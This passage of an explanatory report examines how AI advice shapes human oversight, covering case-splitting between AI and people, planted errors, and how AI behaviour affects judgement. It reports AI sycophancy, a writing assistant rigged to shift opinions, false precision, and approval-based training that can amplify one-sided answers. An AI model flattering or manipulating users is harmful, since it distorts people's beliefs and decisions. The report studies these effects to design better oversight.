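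The trial tested both kinds of warning together, so it cannot show whether the traffic light would have worked without the accuracy figure. The errors may also have been unusually easy for the rating models to detect, because the researchers planted them. Language models are more likely to miss errors that another language model made unprompted, and the registered design included the same GPT-5.1 model among the three raters. If all three miss the same error, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer, which could be worse than no light. The health authority could check for this by testing its raters on old drafts with known, naturally occurring errors.

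### Dividing the cases

The measures so far assume that a person reviews every case. Another option is to let the AI decide some cases and people decide the others. Agarwal and colleagues, whose online fact-checkers trusted their own knowledge too much, developed a method for working out which cases should go to the AI and which to people. It depends on one quantity that an employer can measure, and it works as follows for statements that are either true or false.

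1. The AI estimates the probability x that a statement is true. The estimates must be calibrated, so that 80% of the statements it rates at 80% really are true.
2. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
3. Researchers show people the estimate x and record how often they then classify the statement correctly. They call this share V(x).
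4. For each value of x, they compare the two. Where V(x) is lower, the AI should decide. Where it is higher, a person should.

Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) by having 1,501 people each check 30 statements with estimates from GPT-4o. The participants could search the web, but the AI could not.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the estimate are right |
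|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when the estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. V(x) reflects everything that affects people's accuracy, including laziness, overconfidence and useful knowledge, so the designer doesn't have to measure these separately.

The shape of V also shows how much to tell people about the cases they keep. Suppose the AI rates one statement at 40% and another at 60%. It could report those figures or say "about 50%" for both. Reporting the exact figures is better if the average of V(40%) and V(60%) is higher than V(50%). That holds for every such pair when V curves upwards like a bowl, as it roughly did here. If precise estimates had made people much lazier, V could have curved the other way, and vaguer information would have led to better decisions.

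The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or which other statements are in the set. To test the predictions, Agarwal and colleagues tried five arrangements on about 2,000 new people. The table compares four of these arrangements with letting the AI decide everything.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
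| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |

In the fifth arrangement, people made every decision using a three-level version of the estimates, like a traffic light, and were right 72.5% of the time. All five results fell within 1.6 points of the predictions. People without the AI's estimates did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people.

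Dividing the cases between the AI and people was more accurate than having people review everything, and it cut the average time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. With the AI deciding the high-confidence cases, showing people its estimates for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. So in this setting, an employer could have kept people's judgement fully independent of the AI with almost no loss of accuracy. Where the law or public opinion requires a person to decide every case, the estimates are worth showing, since they raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

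The method can also estimate what happens when the AI improves, because V describes the people. Agarwal and colleagues combined the 2024 measurements with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which could search the web. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. Dividing the cases between people and Sol would give the right answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone and 83.0% if people decided every case with its help. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so people probably have even less to add than estimated.

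The participants were amateurs checking neutral statements from Wikipedia, and V would have to be measured again for professionals or a different task. Nobody would look at the cases the AI decides, so if a software update made it overconfident, its mistakes would pass without review. The office should therefore still check a random sample of those cases. An analyst who sees only uncertain cases also gets the hardest work without the routine practice, as Bainbridge warned. But errors are common among uncertain cases, which makes the analyst less likely to stop looking for them.

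The method cannot determine who should make judgement calls, because neither option is correct and V has nothing to measure. The authority could let the agent decide whether two records belong to the same patient, but it would need another basis for deciding who chooses between a 30-day and a 60-day cut-off.

### Keeping people alert and in practice

Dividing the cases reduces the number of checks but does not stop the remaining ones from lapsing. Airport security has long dealt with this by using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags during ordinary shifts. The machine then notifies the screener that the image was a test, whether they flagged it or missed it.

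A health authority could plant errors in its agent's drafts in the same way. If one draft in 100 contains a real error, planting errors in another five raises the share of drafts with errors from 1% to 6%. That gives the analyst a reason to keep looking and quick feedback on whether the checks work. The authority can also measure what share of errors its analysts catch. But somebody has to write believable errors and make sure none reaches the board. Analysts may also question correct findings more often, as people did when Wolfe's team inserted bursts of frequent targets.

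Airports have used planted images for more than 20 years, but that doesn't show that planting them improves vigilance. In a 2007 paper, Adrian Schwaninger, Franziska Hofer and Olive Wetter used the images to measure screeners' performance at work and found that computer-based training had improved it, including for items that had not appeared in the training. This supports the training and shows that planted cases are a practical measure, but it doesn't show how screeners would have performed if they had never seen a planted image. Weapons in bags also don't closely resemble an AI agent's mistakes, which can take forms nobody thought to plant.

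Scheduled work without AI is meant to prevent the loss of skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. The closest test with AI comes from the colonoscopy studies, in which some doctors alternated between working with and without it. Their unaided detection did not decline over three years in Japan, but it fell within months in Poland. Neither study was designed to test alternation or compared it with using AI all the time, so nobody knows how much unaided work would be enough.

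For the analyst, this might mean preparing one report in ten from the raw records. Those reports would take longer and, if the agent is more accurate, contain more errors. The authority could offset some of these drawbacks by having the agent analyse the same records separately and comparing the results. The analyst would then get practice and feedback, and the board would get two independent estimates.

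*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes designing tools so that clinicians keep doing basic reasoning, such as recalling and ranking possible diagnoses, and also judge whether the AI's output fits the case. This would protect more skills than occasional practice but give up more of the time AI saves. The framework's benefits over months of work are untested.

Training can also let people experience an AI's failures before they depend on it. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen some of its rare failures in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not always enough. Vicente and Matute cite newer studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less, but warn that a bad first impression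 can also put people off a useful system. Medical schools have begun to try such training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then worked with a chatbot.

Most of the evidence for measures that change how people review AI advice comes from single-session studies. Buçinca's participants took about 15 minutes, the clinicians who compared the two orders had an hour, and the registered plan for the traffic-light trial allowed about 75 minutes. The effects of any of these measures could fade with repeated use. An analyst who must enter an estimate before opening each draft may type 3% every week out of habit, and one who has seen 200 green lights may stop reading the drafts beneath them. Planted errors could reveal both problems, provided the authority keeps planting them after the first few months.

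## How the AI's own behaviour affects human judgement

An employer can decide when an analyst sees the agent's draft, but the agent's developer largely determines how the draft presents its findings. The clinic, for example, meets the authority's threshold with a 30-day cut-off for readmissions but misses it with a 60-day one. One agent might write that the clinic works and should keep its funding. Another might report both results, point out that the outcome depends on the cut-off and ask which one the authority cares about. Both agents calculate correctly, but only the second makes it obvious that the analyst has a decision to make.

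### Behaviours that sway people

In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, where people chose the agent's option 86% of the time, the agent usually stated its preference first and always argued for one side. An agent can also mislead people without arguing, by showing them only one valid result. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people what they believed about a question, showed them AI analysis of relevant data and then asked again. Different reasonable methods of analysing the data gave a range of answers. Some people saw a single analysis with a result at one end of that range, while others saw several analyses. Those who saw several gave less weight to the extreme result and ended up closer to the middle. People rarely thought of alternative methods unprompted.

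An AI that helps people with wording can also change their opinions. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

An AI can also win undue agreement by sounding too certain. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less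 and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree too readily with its user, makes people surer of what they already think. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. An analyst who already believes in the clinic could likewise become more confident because an agent agrees, even with no new evidence.

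An AI assistant that stops to ask questions seems to involve people more in decisions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compares Claude Code with Aporia, a coding assistant that questions users about the design of their program. Users made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. One said they would have missed at least five of theirs without the questions. The count does not show how independently people decided, though, because the assistant's questions also influence which options people consider.

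Agents already ask for clarification some of the time. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex goals in Anthropic's study of agent use, Claude did so in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. But an agent can only ask about choices it recognises. If it treats 30 days as the standard cutoff for a hospital readmission, it will not ask whether to use a different one.

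### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways an AI could distort a person's judgement, which they illustrate with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

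- **Beliefs:** the AI leads the person to think that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Values:** the person cares about the forest, but the AI's influence leads them to adopt the view that economic needs come first.
- **Actions:** the person asks the AI to write a public comment, and the comment does not express what they think.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, because transcripts rarely show what a person truly values. For values and actions, they looked for users who handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. They treat deference as harmful only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with the person's own values.

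Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Including moderate cases, the overall rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% for software development. The researchers also found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their values (0.018%). These last figures are probably too low, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never tell it.

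Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by agreeing with their doubtful claims. The next most common cause of this risk was false precision, such as a specific answer to a question that nobody could answer exactly. Invented information was less common, so a reviewer who checks only for made-up facts would miss much of the problem.

The low rate in technical work is only mildly reassuring for a health authority. The classifiers looked for patterns such as delusions that the AI confirmed and users who let the AI run their lives. They would probably not count an agent that chose the 30-day cut-off without saying so. They were also imprecise. More than 95% of the main classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

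### Training on approval

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Even users who showed signs of adopting false beliefs gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they had not noticed the beliefs were false. Users who showed signs of having acted or made value judgements against their own values gave ratings well below average and often expressed regret.

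People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. But if people do approve of answers that weaken their judgement, training on approval could make the problem worse, because developers commonly train a preference model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then reward the AI for answers that score highly.

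A standard simplified model of this training shows how a slight preference can become a strong habit. Suppose people prefer a one-sided answer to an equally accurate balanced one in a share q of comparisons. Training then multiplies the odds that the AI gives the one-sided answer by

(q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

where a smaller β lets the AI move further from its original behaviour. Take an AI that initially gives each kind of answer half the time, with β = 0.1. If people prefer the one-sided answer 52% of the time, the trained AI gives it 69% of the time. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the trained AI gives it 98% of the time. The model assumes that training continues until it has fully exploited the preference and that nothing else in the training counteracts it.

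Sharma and colleagues found a milder problem when they tested a real preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote prompts that invited bad answers, such as requests to settle a moral question for the user, and generated up to 32 answers to each. Choosing the answer the preference model scored highest did not make distorting answers much more or less common. This suggests that ordinary training neither strongly encourages the behaviour nor corrects it.

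They suggest training on people's long-term outcomes as well as their immediate satisfaction. Someone might approve of an AI-written message to a former partner and regret it the next day, so a later rating could be more informative. The health authority could similarly wait to give its rating until it knew whether the clinic worked, but that could take years.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

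Developers also train models using written descriptions of how they should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI, and that instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

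Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. That concern fits the finding that Claude Code, left to itself, made the same combination of judgement calls in 91% of runs.

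Suppose an analyst writes, "Just tell me whether to keep the clinic open." Under the Model Spec, a model would normally answer, because the instruction is good evidence of what the analyst wants. Claude would normally answer too, because its constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. The constitution notes that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

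The two approaches might lead to different responses if a trainee said they wanted to learn the method and then asked for a finished report. The constitution gives Claude a fairly direct reason to offer help with learning instead. A model following the Model Spec could do the same, but it would have to give the trainee's earlier goal more weight than the latest instruction, or rely on the separate value of human agency.

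What an AI should do is less clear when the user is happy to defer to it but someone else is relying on the user's own judgement. The analyst may not mind who picks the cut-off, while the board believes that an experienced person considered it. If the AI simply answered the question, it would respect the analyst's wishes but leave the board misinformed, unless it also said that the recommendation depended on the cut-off.

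### How models score

Published principles do not show how models behave. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to test 25 models on six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency, which they define as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately. The benchmark tests each behaviour with 500 simulated user messages. An AI grader starts each response at ten points and deducts points for specified faults, and the average score is expressed as a percentage.

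| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a detailed paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
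| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

In the learning test, for example, a response loses seven points if it gives the final answer and four if it asks no guiding questions. One response to a statistics question suggested an experiment the student could try and scored ten, while another explained the answer directly and scored zero.

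The newest models in the study date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Behaviour changed quickly even among the models tested. Twelve older models scored below 10% on asking clarifying questions, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. But Claude models' scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% for some versions of Claude 3.5 to 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, so more capable models do not automatically support agency better.

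Anthropic's models scored highest overall and on leaving important decisions to the user (59.5%, compared with 17.8% for xAI's), but lowest on respecting unusual values.

A single total score would hide an important difference between the tests. In the learning test, the user asks the model not to give the answer, so a low score means models ignored the request. In the decision test, the user asks for a decision, and a model loses points for making one. Someone who thinks an AI should do as its user asks would see a low score as a failure on the learning test but as good service on the decision test. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what agency requires, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

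People also disagreed about how to grade the responses. Among 468 online workers who graded a sample, agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The AI grader's agreement with their average was higher, at 0.58. The benchmark covers only single exchanges with simulated users, so it cannot show whether real people judge better when they use a high-scoring AI.

### Proposals for better behaviour

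Herdagdelen and colleagues proposed that the AI give the best case for each option and that it ask for the user's view first, but they tested neither proposal. The closest test of the first is an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, though it showed people alternative results rather than arguments. According to Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article, seeing the alternatives reduced people's deference to the extreme result by 0.63 on a standardised scale and added about 138 seconds to the review. Nine alternatives were not clearly better than three, so a short list may be enough. However, experts had prepared these alternatives, and an agent that compiles its own list might omit the one that matters.

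Asking for the user's view first could make sycophancy harder to avoid, since the AI in the trial with clinicians tended to repeat diagnoses it had already seen. An agent could instead help people examine their thinking without recommending an answer. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) describes one that comments on which aspects of a decision the user has considered, then suggests directions to explore next. Users chose the agent's default direction in 105 of 232 cases (45%). Even when they chose another, they did not necessarily stay with what they had already explored, so the agent's comments could broaden their thinking without determining its direction. This figure is not comparable with the 86%, because the agent suggested what to think about next, not which conclusion to reach.

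An agent can also flag choices the user never specified. *Sidecar*, a prototype described in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), does this while another agent works. For example, when an agent planning a shared meal chose a formula for the number of dishes, Sidecar flagged the choice. Pipeline Mag reports that among 16 participants, the median rating for considering alternatives they would otherwise have missed rose from 4 to 6, while mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. The study did not isolate the effect of the flags from the rest of the design, and some participants mentioned the tool's novelty.

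Users do not have to wait for developers to add such a feature. Turner suggests giving an assistant standing written instructions to state its judgement calls and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This takes almost no effort to try, but Turner offers no test of whether it works. The instructions would also leave the assistant to decide what counts as a judgement call.

Another proposal is for the AI to report calibrated uncertainty, which is also needed to divide cases between people and AI. Kim's experiment tested uncertain wording but not calibration, and an AI that sounded unsure about everything would also make people less willing to rely on its correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues came closer to testing calibration. When they adjusted explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people judged more accurately which answers to believe. But even perfect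 calibration cannot settle a judgement call such as the choice of cut-off.

### Objections to adding friction

All of these proposals take time, which is wasted if the AI's first answer was good enough. An extra 138 seconds is trivial when a clinic's future is at stake, but over 60 routine choices a day it adds up to 2.3 hours. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues consider it impractical to interrupt people about every unspecified choice, so they show alternatives after the agent has finished. An agent could save more time by running the analysis with both cut-offs and mentioning the choice only if it changed the recommendation.

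A developer that trains its AI to challenge people may also lose users to a more compliant product. Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic model, and Claude's users gave more approval to conversations that put their judgement at risk. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that incentives may explain why newer Claude models maintain social boundaries less firmly. The pressure may be weaker at work, where an employer often chooses the software and bears the consequences of bad decisions, though employers may also prefer whatever produces reports fastest.

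The objection about paternalism is harder to answer, because an AI cannot easily tell an oversight from a deliberate choice. One participant in the Sidecar study, a designer who did not code, found flags about an algorithm irrelevant because she had deliberately left such decisions to the agent. She wanted to know instead where it had got the spacing and the font. In *Why This and Not That?*, some users said they had focused on one aspect of a decision on purpose, and many of them continued to do so. Asking such people to reconsider could annoy them, and refusing to give them an answer would be worse.

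Withholding a view can also deprive people of useful advice. An analyst who asks a more experienced colleague which cut-off to use wants an opinion, not just a list of considerations. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague. An agent could therefore recommend 30 days when asked, as long as it also said that the clinic would miss the threshold at 60 days and explained why someone might prefer the 60-day cut-off.
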